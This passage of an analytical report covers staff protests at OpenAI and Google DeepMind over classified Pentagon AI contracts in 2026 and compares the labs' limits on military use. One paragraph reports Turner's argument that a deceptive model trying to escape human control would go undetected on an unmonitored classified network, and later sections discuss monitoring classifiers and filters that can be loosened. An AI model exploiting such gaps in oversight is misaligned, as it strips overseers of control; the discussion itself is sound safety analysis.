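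Barak wrote that he would rather OpenAI focused first on science, healthcare and education, and that he would have preferred to go slower with classified systems. He therefore agreed with many of the critics that OpenAI had moved too fast, but disagreed with Gao about the agreement's terms.

His comparison with Anthropic is hard to check, but OpenAI's safeguards were probably less distinctive than the company suggested. According to thezvi, who relied partly on private sources, Anthropic's classified deployment already had trained refusals, monitoring classifiers and its own engineers.

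OpenAI's chief information security officer was much more positive, writing that he was "Proud to be at OpenAI" and praising AI that would directly support the armed forces.

By Tuesday, some employees were frustrated that outsiders were treating Anthropic as a hero after it had worked with the Pentagon and Palantir for years with little scrutiny. They had a point, since the military was reportedly using Claude in Iran that week, while OpenAI's models weren't yet ready for classified networks. But we can't judge OpenAI's terms by Anthropic's record. Employees could also resent Anthropic's image and still think the government had treated it badly, and many at OpenAI, including vice presidents and department heads, signed a letter asking the Pentagon to withdraw the designation.

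### What Altman told staff on March 3

The all-hands on Tuesday, March 3, was Altman's first chance to take questions from the whole staff since the deal. US forces had attacked Iran hours after he announced the deal. He told employees they might think the Iran strike was good and the Venezuela invasion bad, but "You don't get to weigh in on that", according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’*.

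The Bloomberg account in NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions* suggests that Altman was largely passing on the Pentagon's condition. The department would listen to OpenAI's expertise about where the technology works, but did not want the company's opinion on whether a military action was a good idea. Some coverage nevertheless treated his remarks as a scolding.

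Altman seems to have agreed with the condition as well. He had written on X that he was "terrified" of AI companies acting as if they were more powerful than the government. Fortune reported that he also called it "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power.

His position is more coherent than it sounds in the quotation. OpenAI claimed the right to limit kinds of use in advance, through its red lines and the model's refusals, while giving up any say over particular operations. An army could hardly work with a supplier that had a say in each raid. But many critics asked for firmer limits on kinds of use, which this argument doesn't rule out. And even if OpenAI has no say over a war, an employee who thinks the war is wrong can still leave or refuse to work on the system.

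Altman also argued that less careful suppliers would do the work if OpenAI refused. According to Tom's Guide's *Leaked transcript*, he predicted that at least one other company, which he suggested could be Elon Musk's xAI, would tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want". He hoped OpenAI would have the best models, so that the government would want to work with it "even if our safety stack annoys them".

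This argument depends on how good the substitute is. xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, but Axios reported that its Grok model was not seen as a full replacement for Claude. If both Anthropic and OpenAI had held out, the Pentagon would have had to choose between a weaker model and a compromise, at least for a while. Altman's hope about having the best models also looked weaker after Hegseth praised Claude's capabilities and then designated Anthropic days later. The argument is stronger over a longer period, because xAI could improve and Google was negotiating too.

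Despite the backlash, Altman said at the same meeting that OpenAI was exploring a deal to put its technology on NATO networks, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Tom's Guide.

### Kalinowski's resignation and the months after

By March 9, Caitlin Kalinowski had resigned over the deal. She had joined OpenAI from Meta in 2024 to oversee robotics hardware, according to The American Bazaar (2026). She wrote that AI has an important role in national security, but that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got".

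NPR's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* reported that she objected to the process more than to any executives, and that she expressed "deep respect" for Altman and the team. Her complaint was mainly about haste, but the two issues she thought the company had rushed were the substantive ones. OpenAI replied that its agreement offered a workable path for responsible national security uses and made its red lines clear.

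Her resignation was the clearest individual protest at OpenAI, but it probably had no effect on the Pentagon, because she led robotics hardware, which had little to do with running a language model in a secure cloud.

Hvylya reported that at least two senior employees left OpenAI, one of them for Anthropic. Kalinowski said she was taking a little time off, so she was presumably not the one who joined Anthropic. The report is secondhand, and people move between the two labs for many reasons, including money.

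Some OpenAI employees also signed the amicus brief for Anthropic on March 9. By early December 2026, no later resignation or staff petition at OpenAI over the classified deal had become widely known, even after the September documents showed that the Pentagon had asked for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI's denial that it had agreed to this wording may have satisfied staff. Those who objected most strongly may also have already left or given up.

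### Which changes staff can take credit for

The table compares what critics wanted with what had publicly changed by December 2026.

| What critics wanted | Who pressed for it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cover commercially acquired data about Americans | Outside lawyers and reporters; Anthropic in its own talks | Added March 2 |
| Keep military intelligence agencies out | Mostly outside critics | Affirmed March 2, unless the parties sign a further agreement |
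| More than "all lawful purposes" | Gao, among others | The phrase stayed |
| Firmer limits on autonomous weapons | Outside lawyers; Kalinowski wanted more deliberation | Not part of the March 2 additions |
| Independent lawyers to review the contract | Wang and other staff | No known review |

The changes match the outside criticism more closely than they match what the named employees asked for. On the day Altman announced them, Fortune (2026) quoted Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, raising the same problem with purchased data that Amodei had raised. The new clause addressed it. The most distinctive staff demand, for independent review, seems not to have been met.

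Customers were leaving too. Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* reported that uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by nearly 300%. If few people uninstall ChatGPT on a normal day, almost four times that number is still a small share of its users, but executives couldn't know that Sunday how much higher it would go.

Staff, customers and lawyers all objected over the same weekend, so the timing doesn't show how much each group mattered. Most likely, outside lawyers and reporters identified what to fix, while staff and customers gave Altman a reason to fix it within three days. Staff probably had more influence on the executives' explanations than on the new terms. Kahn thought some of the executives' posts that weekend were meant to calm employees, and The Information reported that Altman, Mulligan and Barak were also trying to calm them inside the company.

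The Pentagon may also have given up little by accepting the changes. One official told Axios that the new language showed the fight with Anthropic "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". The clause that satisfied OpenAI's critics also helped the Pentagon argue that Anthropic had been the unreasonable party.

OpenAI's staff had unusual leverage that week because the Pentagon needed a replacement for Claude within six months, and OpenAI's engineers would have to build its safeguards and help install it. No group of them is known to have refused to do the work until the company improved the terms.

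## Google's removed weapons pledge and its classified contract, 2025–2026

Google signed a classified contract with the Pentagon on April 27, 2026, two months after OpenAI did. Google's employees had more warning than OpenAI's, and hundreds objected before the signing. But they could no longer appeal to the company's promise not to supply AI for weapons, because Google had removed that promise, along with one about surveillance, in February 2025.

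### The February 2025 removal

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, co-wrote the blog post that announced the change. The post cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the decision.

Hassabis gave a fuller defense in an interview. Alex Turner, the former DeepMind researcher who organized the letter to Jeff Dean, quotes it in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. Hassabis said the world had become much more dangerous and that nobody could take it for granted that democratic values would win. He argued that Google therefore had to work with governments, which would also help it work with regulated industries such as banking and health care. He denied that the company had compromised, saying its fundamental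 principle had always been, and still was, that a project's benefits must "substantially outweigh the risk of harm".

The 2018 principles listed things Google wouldn't do, though Hassabis may be right that the company also always weighed benefits against harms. The list helped employees because anyone could check a proposed contract against it. Weighing a contract's benefits requires knowing its details, and the people who know them usually want to sign it. Turner credits the list with leading Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract in 2018. He argues that people commit to a principle in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later.

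Hassabis has a reasonable argument against fixed lists. Interviewed for *The Infinity Machine*, a book about him, he said that people who write bright-line rules years in advance will "probably draw the lines in the wrong places". The wording of Google's pledge supports him, since it arguably wouldn't have excluded Project Maven. But that is a reason to revise the list, and Google removed the section without putting other banned uses in its place.

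DeepMind's staff had their own reasons to care about Google's pledge. According to Turner, DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014 on an explicit promise that Google would never use its AI for military or weapons purposes. In 2018, the founders and DeepMind itself signed a public pledge against lethal autonomous weapons.

Some of these employees had been protesting before Google changed its AI principles. TIME reported that nearly 200 people at DeepMind signed a letter in 2024 asking Google to drop its military contracts. They believed that militaries engaged in warfare were buying DeepMind's technology and that this violated the principles. TIME described a growing dispute between the AI division and Google Cloud, which sells the company's services to governments and militaries. About six months later, Google changed the principles, so the signers could no longer make the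 same argument.

Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who left Google in 2023, said in April 2025 that he was "very disappointed" by the change. He speculated that Google feared the Trump administration would treat it badly if it wouldn't make weapons, but said he had no inside information.

Some of the clearest objections from current staff came more than a year later. In May 2026, unionizing DeepMind workers asked Google to restore the pledge. On his last day at the company, Turner pointed out in a discussion channel that Hassabis couldn't both remove the bans and claim that nothing had changed. He writes that many colleagues expressed disappointment. Some of them had probably said little in 2025, when the change was still only text missing from a web page.

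### The case for refusing all classified work

Google was a large supplier to the Pentagon by early 2026. It had won a share of a $9 billion military cloud contract in December 2022, while the weapons pledge was still in force. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil with Google's Gemini chatbot. In March 2026 Google began offering AI agents on unclassified systems to the Pentagon's three million personnel. The agents did office work such as summarizing meeting notes and building budgets.

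That month the Pentagon's Emil Michael told Bloomberg that the department would "start with unclassified because that's where most of the users are" and then move on to classified and top secret systems. He confirmed that talks with Google had begun. Google's staff could therefore anticipate a specific contract, which OpenAI's staff couldn't in January 2024.

On Monday, April 27, Google employees sent chief executive Sundar Pichai a letter asking him to refuse classified military AI work. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes its opening, where the signers said they were "deeply concerned" about the negotiations. The Next Web counted more than 580 signers, and later reports gave more than 600. More than 20 were directors, senior directors or vice presidents, and others were senior DeepMind researchers. Two-thirds let the organizers publish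 their names, and the other roughly 190 asked to stay anonymous for fear of retaliation.

The signers argued that AI systems can centralize power and make mistakes. Google couldn't see how people used its model on an isolated classified network, so it couldn't detect or stop a breach of the contract's limits. The signers concluded that the only way to guarantee that Google had no part in such harms was to "reject any classified workloads". Otherwise, the harms might happen "without our knowledge or the power to stop them".

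This request was much more demanding than the ones in February, when employees asked their companies to keep two red lines. If the April signers were right about classified networks, even carefully written red lines wouldn't help much, because Google would never learn that anyone had crossed them. Critics of Anthropic's Palantir partnership had raised the same problem in 2024, but they only wanted someone to monitor the customer.

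Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London who signed the letter, told Bloomberg that management had mostly answered workers' concerns by encouraging them to trust leadership to sign good contracts. "But it's all left very broad," she said. Agents worried her most because they act so independently. She compared supplying them to giving away a very powerful tool along with any control over its use.

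The signers' concern about visibility was well founded, but refusing would have guaranteed only that Google had no part in a misuse. It wouldn't have prevented the misuse, since OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to supply classified systems. The signers' word "only" is also too strong for anyone who would accept less than a guarantee. For example, Google could have asked for inspections by an outside auditor with a security clearance, or for its own cleared engineers to watch how the military used the model.

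Refusing all classified work would also have excluded harmless or defensive projects, such as planning supply routes or shooting down missiles. Turner didn't think "no classified contracts" was the right line, but he thought it was better than no line and signed the letter.

Managers commonly reassured staff that Google was only providing "API access" to its commercial models. An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model. The model usually runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can scan the requests and block some. Turner guesses that for the military, Google instead supplies servers that run Gemini inside a secure government data center and send nothing back, which fits the isolation that classified systems require. If he is right, the managers' description was accurate, but staff would have wrongly taken it to mean that Google could supervise how the military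 used the models.

Turner also argues from AI safety research that a deceptive model would be harder to catch on a classified network. Developers hope to catch such a model by reading its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. This takes trained people with access to the text. Google's staff wouldn't have access on a classified network, and Turner expects that the military by default wouldn't have anyone with the training. An AI that tried to escape human control would then be weakly supervised in a place with access to powerful decision-makers and infrastructure. Turner hopes the military will develop the expertise itself, perhaps with help from the government's AI testing center, rather than have Google read its secrets.

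This argument matters only to people who worry about AI takeover, as many at DeepMind do. It gives them a reason to oppose an unmonitored deployment even if they completely trust the Pentagon's intentions.

Google's withdrawal from the Pentagon's drone swarm contest shows that internal review could still limit the company's military work. Google left the contest, which OpenAI also joined, in February 2026, even though its proposal had advanced. It officially blamed a lack of "resourcing", but records seen by Bloomberg refer to an internal ethics review before the decision. The news came out just after the classified contract, and The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* remarked that Google had set a limit, but not the one its employees had asked for.

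Google's withdrawal from the drone project suggests that management would not agree to everything the Pentagon wanted. It also supports the signers' argument, since reviewers could object to the project only because they knew its purpose. Under a contract covering every lawful use, they have no specific use to review.

The number of signers was respectable but well below the nearly 4,000 of 2018 and the roughly 800 Google employees who, by The Next Web's count, signed the February letter supporting Anthropic. Employees who wanted two limits may not have wanted to rule out all classified work. Some may also have been more willing to praise a competitor's decision than to ask their own chief executive to give up a contract.

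### Google signs

Google signed the contract on the day it received the letter, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. Lawyers on both sides had presumably agreed on most of the text by then, so 600 signatures that Monday were very unlikely to change it. The contract allows "any lawful government purpose" and gives Google no veto over how the government uses the model. Turner learned of the deal at 11:45 that night from a group chat on the messaging app Signal. He writes that Google never announced it internally.

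The next day, after the news had broken, Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company, Alphabet, told staff in a memo, "We have proudly worked with defence departments since Google's earliest days". The Financial Times' *Google told staff it is ‘proud’ of Pentagon AI contract* also quotes him as saying that it remained important to support national security "in a thoughtful and responsible way".

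The signers had asked Google to stay off networks where it couldn't see what its model was doing, and pride in earlier work didn't address that request. Walker was right that Google had never renounced all defense work, and the 2018 principles had allowed much of it, but many of the signers could have agreed with both points.

Spokeswoman Jenn Crider publicly said Google was proud to belong to a "broad consortium" of AI labs and technology companies supporting national security. IBTimes UK's *Google Brushes Off Staff Revolt Over 'Proudly' Signing Trump Pentagon AI Deal* also quotes her as saying that the company remained committed to a consensus about what AI should not be used for. Such a consensus may restrain officials who share it, but it doesn't help Google identify officials who don't share it.

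Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, told Business Insider that he was "speechless" at the signing and "incredibly ashamed", according to IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed*. He criticized his employer under his own name while still working there, which a third of the letter's signers had been afraid to do.

### Turner's attempt to stop the contract

Turner's essay, published on July 15, is the most detailed account of how an employee tried to change the decision from inside, but it is one participant's version. He wrote it after quitting in protest, and he quotes some of his own messages but withholds most of what Dean told him. He says he avoided the press throughout the campaign, even off the record.

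Turner first wrote to Dean on February 9 about Google's sales to immigration agencies, after federal officers killed two people in January. Dean suggested emailing Pichai, Hassabis and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. When they ignored the emails, Turner went back to Dean, who agreed to have lunch with him in March. By then the Pentagon had threatened Anthropic, and Turner was mainly trying to prevent a military contract without limits.

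Turner didn't expect to win Pichai over with moral arguments. He assumed Google would sign unless signing hurt the company more than refusing, so he tried to make signing less attractive. In DeepMind's discussion channel, he pointed out weaknesses in the safeguards OpenAI had announced, so that colleagues wouldn't be satisfied if Google offered similar ones. Some of his later posts gave people a way to hint that they would leave if Google signed. He also knew that certain senior people read the channel, so he could use it to make arguments that would have seemed presumptuous for a research scientist to send them directly.

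Turner focused mainly on Dean. In a shorter account for Transformer, a publication about AI, Turner says explicitly that he wanted Dean to threaten to leave. He thought Dean had, in a sense, already agreed to this by signing the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons.

Turner had a good reason to rely on Dean instead of a group, although the plan would fail if Dean refused. If several senior researchers told Pichai they would quit, he could offer each of them a $15 million bonus to stay. If a few accepted, the others wouldn't know how many were still committed, and each might decide that quitting alone would achieve nothing. This problem doesn't arise with one person whose departure would be a disaster. Turner did arrange some support, and several senior employees signaled that they would back Dean if he confronted Pichai.

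### A counteroffer for Google to make

Turner expected that if Dean threatened to leave, Pichai would ask what it would take to keep him. If Dean asked only for a better contract, Google might produce one that merely looked better. Turner therefore took vacation days to write the Framework, a 25-page proposal with limits Google could offer the Pentagon.

Under the Framework, Google wouldn't provide AI for systems that select and attack targets without appropriate human control over each engagement. A neutral auditor acceptable to both sides would check this. The military could still use the AI for logistics, research and defenses against incoming missiles. Google also wouldn't let customers turn bulk data into profiles of people who weren't already under investigation. If the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use", Google would ask to see the legal memoranda justifying the intended uses, and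 would turn down any uses that didn't meet its standards.

A board of seven senior employees, appointed by the chief scientist, would review contracts. Google Cloud would get two of the seats. The board could only give advice and could delay a deal by no more than ten days, but a yearly report to all of Google's AI employees would list each time executives overrode it.

The request was fairly modest. Pichai could have ignored the board's advice, but thousands of researchers inside the company would have learned that he had, and that publicity would have given the board its power. Turner consulted experts in military and surveillance law, one of whom called the Framework "actually pretty good". He also added a few provisions so that Google could negotiate them away, such as letting the board appeal to Alphabet's directors.

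He had been less careful with the February letter to Dean, which sought protection from surveillance for Americans only. He now regrets this and advises others not to "negotiate away what you want before the negotiations even begin".

### How the proposal stalled

Turner met Dean for lunch on March 17 and suggested that he lead the review board. Dean didn't take up the idea. Turner won't disclose the rest of the conversation.

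On April 1 Turner sent the Framework to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. The two read his message but didn't answer. After a reminder, one of them sent him to members of their team, who seemed excited but told him he wouldn't hear back for months. Turner warned that there might not be time, because Hegseth's January order on "any lawful use" had set a 180-day deadline of July 8. He also offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions. The senior staff again didn't reply, and Google signed the classified contract within weeks.

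In March, senior managers assured Turner that Google wouldn't sign. He didn't believe them, and wrote them a memo explaining why he expected the company to give in. He pointed out that Google had voluntarily handed a student protester's information to immigration authorities, held many government contracts and faced government antitrust cases. He doesn't think the memo persuaded any of them.

Turner was right about what Google would do, but this doesn't show that the managers were lying. If they worked at DeepMind, they may have had little say over contracts that Google Cloud was negotiating. They may also have believed what executives above them had said.

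Google's leaders would presumably point out that the policy staff received a long, unsolicited document from a researcher outside their team during sensitive negotiations. Turner acknowledges that there may have been "some unknown but legitimate complication". He also accepts that the Pentagon would have refused the Framework's terms, so executives who had already decided to sign would have gained little by evaluating it. He argues that Google could then have turned down the contract.

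Hassabis has long defended working from the inside. After failing to negotiate a separate legal structure for DeepMind, he decided that building trust with Google's leaders would do more for safety, because he would be "at the table" when a problem came up. He also doubted that a governance board would do the right thing under pressure. Turner replies that a person at the table faces the same pressure, with less transparency and with shares and friendships to protect. He asks what Hassabis's seat achieved, since the contract's ethical limits weren't binding. He concedes that Hassabis might have averted something worse. The drone withdrawal may be an example, although nobody has shown that Hassabis was behind it.

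Turner is a good source on what he did and when. He is less reliable on why other people acted as they did, and he sometimes draws strong conclusions from missing evidence. For example, he infers that Dean never threatened to quit because the contract lacks binding terms. But if the Pentagon was going to refuse such terms anyway, Dean could have made the threat without getting them. Dean stayed for three months after the signing, which is better evidence for Turner's view.

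Turner also reports that one senior person, whom he doesn't name, worked hard to stop the deal. There may have been others he never heard about.

### After the contract

In early May, DeepMind employees in London asked Google to recognize two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, which would create the first union at a frontier lab. Nolan (2026) reports in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that 98% of the CWU's members at DeepMind voted for the bid. This is weak evidence of support across DeepMind, because the union didn't publish turnout and the roughly 1,000 staff it hoped to represent had not held a vote. The workers wanted Google to end the US and Israeli militaries' use of its AI, restore the 2018 pledge, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. They also planned "research strikes",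 in which they would stop work on core products such as Gemini. Google replied that the request was at a very early stage, that there had been "no vote to unionize" and that it valued constructive dialogue with employees. One researcher told Nolan that employees' leverage had never been very direct and came from making controversial projects too costly to continue.

Turner left because of the contract, although he had already been considering leaving. He writes that he would probably have stayed a few more months if Google hadn't signed, but that afterward he "just couldn't do any more work". He turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he published the essay, which makes his motives easier to trust than those of someone who resigns in protest and takes a better-paid job at a competitor.

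In July Turner knew of only one other person who had left over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on security for Android phones. Mayrhofer wrote that management had "lost its moral compass". *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026) reported in June that he had come to see his decision to leave as "unavoidable". He was senior, but Google didn't need him to run Gemini for the Pentagon. Turner can't have known everyone's reasons for leaving, but even if several times as many people left over the deal, they would be fewer than the dozen or so who resigned over Maven.

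DeepMind then lost people who mattered much more to Gemini. On August 5, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman, and Dean and several other senior researchers announced they were leaving. In Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026), three current employees and one former employee said insiders were wondering whether Google had lost its way in AI. They blamed delayed models, the departures and a "bruising internal fight over defense contracts".

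So the contract lost Google some goodwill among people it needed. But the loss came after the signing, and it cannot be separated from the delays and the appeal of founding a startup. Executives deciding in April would have had trouble predicting it, let alone weighing it against the Pentagon's displeasure.

### The October resignations

Liguori resigned in October over what Google was already doing for the US and Israeli militaries. She said she could no longer work for a company that was going to help kill people or make it easier to "escalate the brutality of war" (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Biddle contrasts her with the AI researchers who had quit over fears that AI might turn against humanity.

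She had joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently, which could reduce carbon emissions. The work came to trouble her because it was so far removed from weapons. She called it "building the nice face of the devil" in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026). She felt hypocritical talking about the good AI could do while nobody around her mentioned Project Nimbus.

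Nimbus is a $1.2 billion contract that Google and Amazon signed with Israel in 2021 to provide cloud services. Its terms prevent either company from shutting down the service or denying it to particular government bodies. Google has said the work isn't directed at "highly sensitive or classified military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence services". Biddle reports that the contract supplies AI tools to Israel's military and its leading weapons manufacturers. Both statements could be true, since armies also do ordinary office work. But Google can do little if a customer it can't cut off starts using the service for something else.

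Liguori's activism began the day she returned to work after the birth of her first child. The day after Google announced the Pentagon contract, she stopped working in protest, using a mixture of sick leave and vacation. In the resignation letter she sent to colleagues, she urged them to "stay human". She wrote that she no longer believed DeepMind's technology would benefit society overall, and that racing to deploy AI agents would be "a net evil".

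Kirsch also resigned that month. His published criticism was mostly about the classified contract and how Google makes such decisions. According to Turner, Kirsch had argued in the essay *Trust is not Governance* that having well-meaning people in senior positions had not produced results. Turner had reached the same conclusion separately.

The objectors wanted different things. Turner would have accepted a military contract with binding limits and an auditor, and he was happy for Google to help shoot down missiles. Such a contract would have done nothing about Nimbus and probably wouldn't have persuaded Liguori to stay. Both signed the April letter, but Turner thought refusing all classified work was more than necessary, and that refusal would still have left much of what Liguori objected to in place. No single concession could have satisfied all of Google's critics, which may have made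 executives less inclined to offer any.

Fear of retaliation also makes it hard to judge how many employees agreed with them. Some employees signed the April letter anonymously, a DeepMind employee who supported the union would speak to Nolan only without being named, and Turner had recruited signers privately. These precautions don't show that Google punished anyone for opposing the contract, but fear of punishment, justified or not, presumably kept some employees who agreed with the letter from signing even anonymously.

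Leaving doesn't automatically remove the danger, since a company can try to restrict what former employees say. Breese reports that Liguori helped force a reversal on gagging former staff. This may have mattered more than her resignation. Google could easily replace an engineer who worked on power grids, so most of her leverage came from being free to explain why she had left.

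## What the remaining military-use limits say and whether staff won them

The classified contract that Turner resigned over mentions domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, as do the terms at OpenAI and Anthropic. But the three sets of terms bind the Pentagon to very different degrees, and some of the labs are more likely than others to notice a breach.

OpenAI has published extracts from its contract, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described Anthropic's terms in its August ruling. Google has published nothing similar, but eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes The Information's reporting on its clause. Meta has published its standard Llama license, but not any conditions it attaches to its exceptions for defense users.

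The Anthropic column lists the limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude before the blacklisting. Anthropic still stands by those limits, but by September the Pentagon had moved most of its classified work to other models, so the limits now restrict the Pentagon very little.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | May not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law or policy requires human control | No "lethal autonomous warfare" | "Should not be used for" autonomous weapons without appropriate human control | Standard license bans military use; Meta exempts chosen users |
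| Domestic surveillance | No intentional "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons", including with bought data | No "mass surveillance of Americans" | "Should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance | No public terms for exempted users |
| Foreign surveillance | Allowed within existing law; military intelligence agencies need a further agreement | Foreign intelligence analysis allowed | No reported limit | No public terms for exempted users |
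| Human oversight | Only where existing rules require it | A person must be involved in lethal force | "Appropriate", with no reported definition | No public terms for exempted users |
| Who interprets the rule | OpenAI sets its own filters; the Pentagon decides in practice what is lawful | Both parties; Anthropic would rule on exceptions, by the Pentagon's account | The government, for any lawful decision | Meta chooses the users, who then judge their own conduct |
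| Detecting or stopping a breach | Filters, cleared staff, right to terminate | Anthropic can't see prompts or shut the model off | No veto; Google must help change its filters on request | Meta can't see or shut off downloaded copies |

### Prohibitions, statements of intent and duties to obey the law

Anthropic's two limits were prohibitions, meaning they ruled out a use whether or not it was legal. Even if Congress had passed a law allowing mass surveillance of Americans, the Pentagon would have broken Anthropic's terms by using Claude for it.

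Even so, the weapons limit was narrow. All four labs' 2025 contracts listed "autonomous systems" among the areas in which the Pentagon hoped to refine their models. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies machine learning in war, told The Intercept that this casts doubt on the limits the labs claim to have set. The contract language doesn't show that Anthropic contradicted itself, since autonomous systems include unarmed machines such as supply drones. But employees would have been wrong to think the red line kept Claude away from all autonomous military machines.

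A duty to obey existing law adds much less. OpenAI's February contract barred the model from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon already had to follow those rules, but breaking the law would now also breach the contract and allow OpenAI to end it. TechYes quotes a post in which Altman described the arrangement fairly accurately. He wrote that the Pentagon "reflects" the principles "in law and policy" and that OpenAI had put them into the agreement.

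One weakness of this approach is that the Pentagon can change its own policies. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes wouldn't loosen it. The published extracts only partly support this. The testing requirement cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by its date, January 25, 2023, but the clause about human control has no date. On a plain reading, if Hegseth dropped a policy requiring human control, that clause would stop requiring it too. An unpublished part of the contract may settle the point.

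Google's clause is closer to a statement of intent. The parties agree that the system is "not intended for, and should not be used for, domestic mass surveillance" or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. "Not intended for" describes the parties' purpose when they signed, and "should not" ordinarily expresses advice. Lawyers who want to create a duty usually write "shall not". A court might still give the clause some weight, but the same contract denies Google any right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making".

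The clause is also ambiguous about surveillance. The words "without appropriate human oversight and control" follow both uses, so they may qualify both. If they do, the parties expressed no intention to avoid mass surveillance that has appropriate human oversight and control.

OpenAI's March 2 amendment is firmer than Google's clause but harder to classify. Under it, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", but the sentence begins with "Consistent with applicable laws" and a list of statutes. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that the clause bars only surveillance that those laws already forbid. Reading it as a broader ban seems more natural to me, because the next sentence mentions commercially acquired data, and there would have been little reason to add that if lawful purchases were exempt.

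OpenAI's amended clause goes further than Anthropic's limit in one respect. It omits the word "mass", so deliberately tracking a single American could violate it.

None of the known limits protects people outside the United States from mass surveillance. OpenAI's contract requires a defined foreign intelligence purpose for handling private information, but Pentagon directives already required one. Anthropic had allowed foreign intelligence analysis since its June 2024 exceptions.

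### Location data bought from a broker

Suppose a Pentagon office buys a year of location records from a data broker, covering a million phones in an American city but containing no names. An analyst asks a model to find every phone that was at a certain protest and work out where each one is kept overnight. The home addresses are enough to identify most of the owners. Amodei has argued that the government can buy such records without a warrant, so assume all of this is legal.

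Anthropic's terms would have barred tracking thousands of protesters, which is mass surveillance on any ordinary definition. They might not have barred tracking just one. Anthropic told the Pentagon that AI changes what is possible in surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address", and it meant cases like this. But Anthropic would probably never have found out about the tracking, because it can't see the risk scores for the Pentagon's prompts. The tool that produces those scores also can't block anything.

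Under OpenAI's original contract, the analyst could probably have gone ahead. It barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information", and only as consistent with existing legal authorities. Axios pointed out that this would have left bought location data, web browsing data and financial information "up for grabs". The word "unconstrained" left another gap, since almost any internal procedure is a constraint.

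The March amendment closes most of this gap. In it, the Pentagon "understands" the limit to prohibit deliberate tracking of Americans, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Searching for protesters is deliberate tracking, so the limit covers it. If the office belonged to the National Security Agency, it would also need a further agreement before using OpenAI's services.

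But suppose the analyst is looking for foreign spies, and has the model chart the movements of all million phones in the same records to find the few with suspicious patterns. The Pentagon could claim that it was deliberately tracking foreigners and only incidentally tracking Americans. I don't know whether that argument would succeed. OpenAI's filters would also have trouble with this case, because a file of coordinates and device numbers doesn't show anyone's nationality or what the analyst intends to do with the result.

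Under Google's reported terms, the Pentagon could probably run either search. Each would count as a "lawful government purpose" if the purchase was lawful, the clause on surveillance is advisory, and the analyst herself might count as the human oversight. Google could object to the work but could not veto it.

For a contractor that runs Llama on its own servers, the answer depends on what Meta agreed to when it made the exception. Meta would learn of the search only if someone told it.

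### What the technical safeguards can enforce

OpenAI relies more than the other labs on technology to back up its limits. The company says that supplying its models only through the cloud rules out fully autonomous weapons, because these would need the model to run on the weapon itself.

That is true of a weapon that has to keep working when an enemy jams its radio link. It is less convincing for a weapon with a good connection, which could send images to a model in a data center and get a target back. Cloud-only supply makes some autonomous weapons impractical but does not rule out all of them. It does not prevent surveillance, because a data broker's records can be analyzed in the cloud.

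The cloud matters more because OpenAI can run and update its own classifiers there. Anthropic had no such control once it handed over a model. This makes the Pentagon's case against Anthropic rather odd. On February 27 the Pentagon signed with OpenAI, which advertises continuing control over what its model will answer. Three days later, Emil Michael called Anthropic a danger in a memorandum, partly because it might disable Claude or change its behavior during a war. Either the Pentagon trusted OpenAI more, or this danger wasn't its main reason for the designation.

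By contrast, Tom's Hardware reports that Google's contract requires it to help modify its safety settings and filters when the government asks. The Next Web says Google supplies API access on classified networks. Even if Google's filters run there, the government can have them loosened, which makes them more like default settings than limits. This is presumably part of why Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) called Google's contract more permissive than OpenAI's.

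Unlike filters, refusals are trained into the model by the lab, so they work on any network without monitoring. The consumer version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to help prioritize drone strikes. A model that refused such requests on a military network would be nearly useless for targeting, and the Pentagon wanted fewer refusals. In a January memo, Hegseth demanded models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", as quoted in an April court order reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

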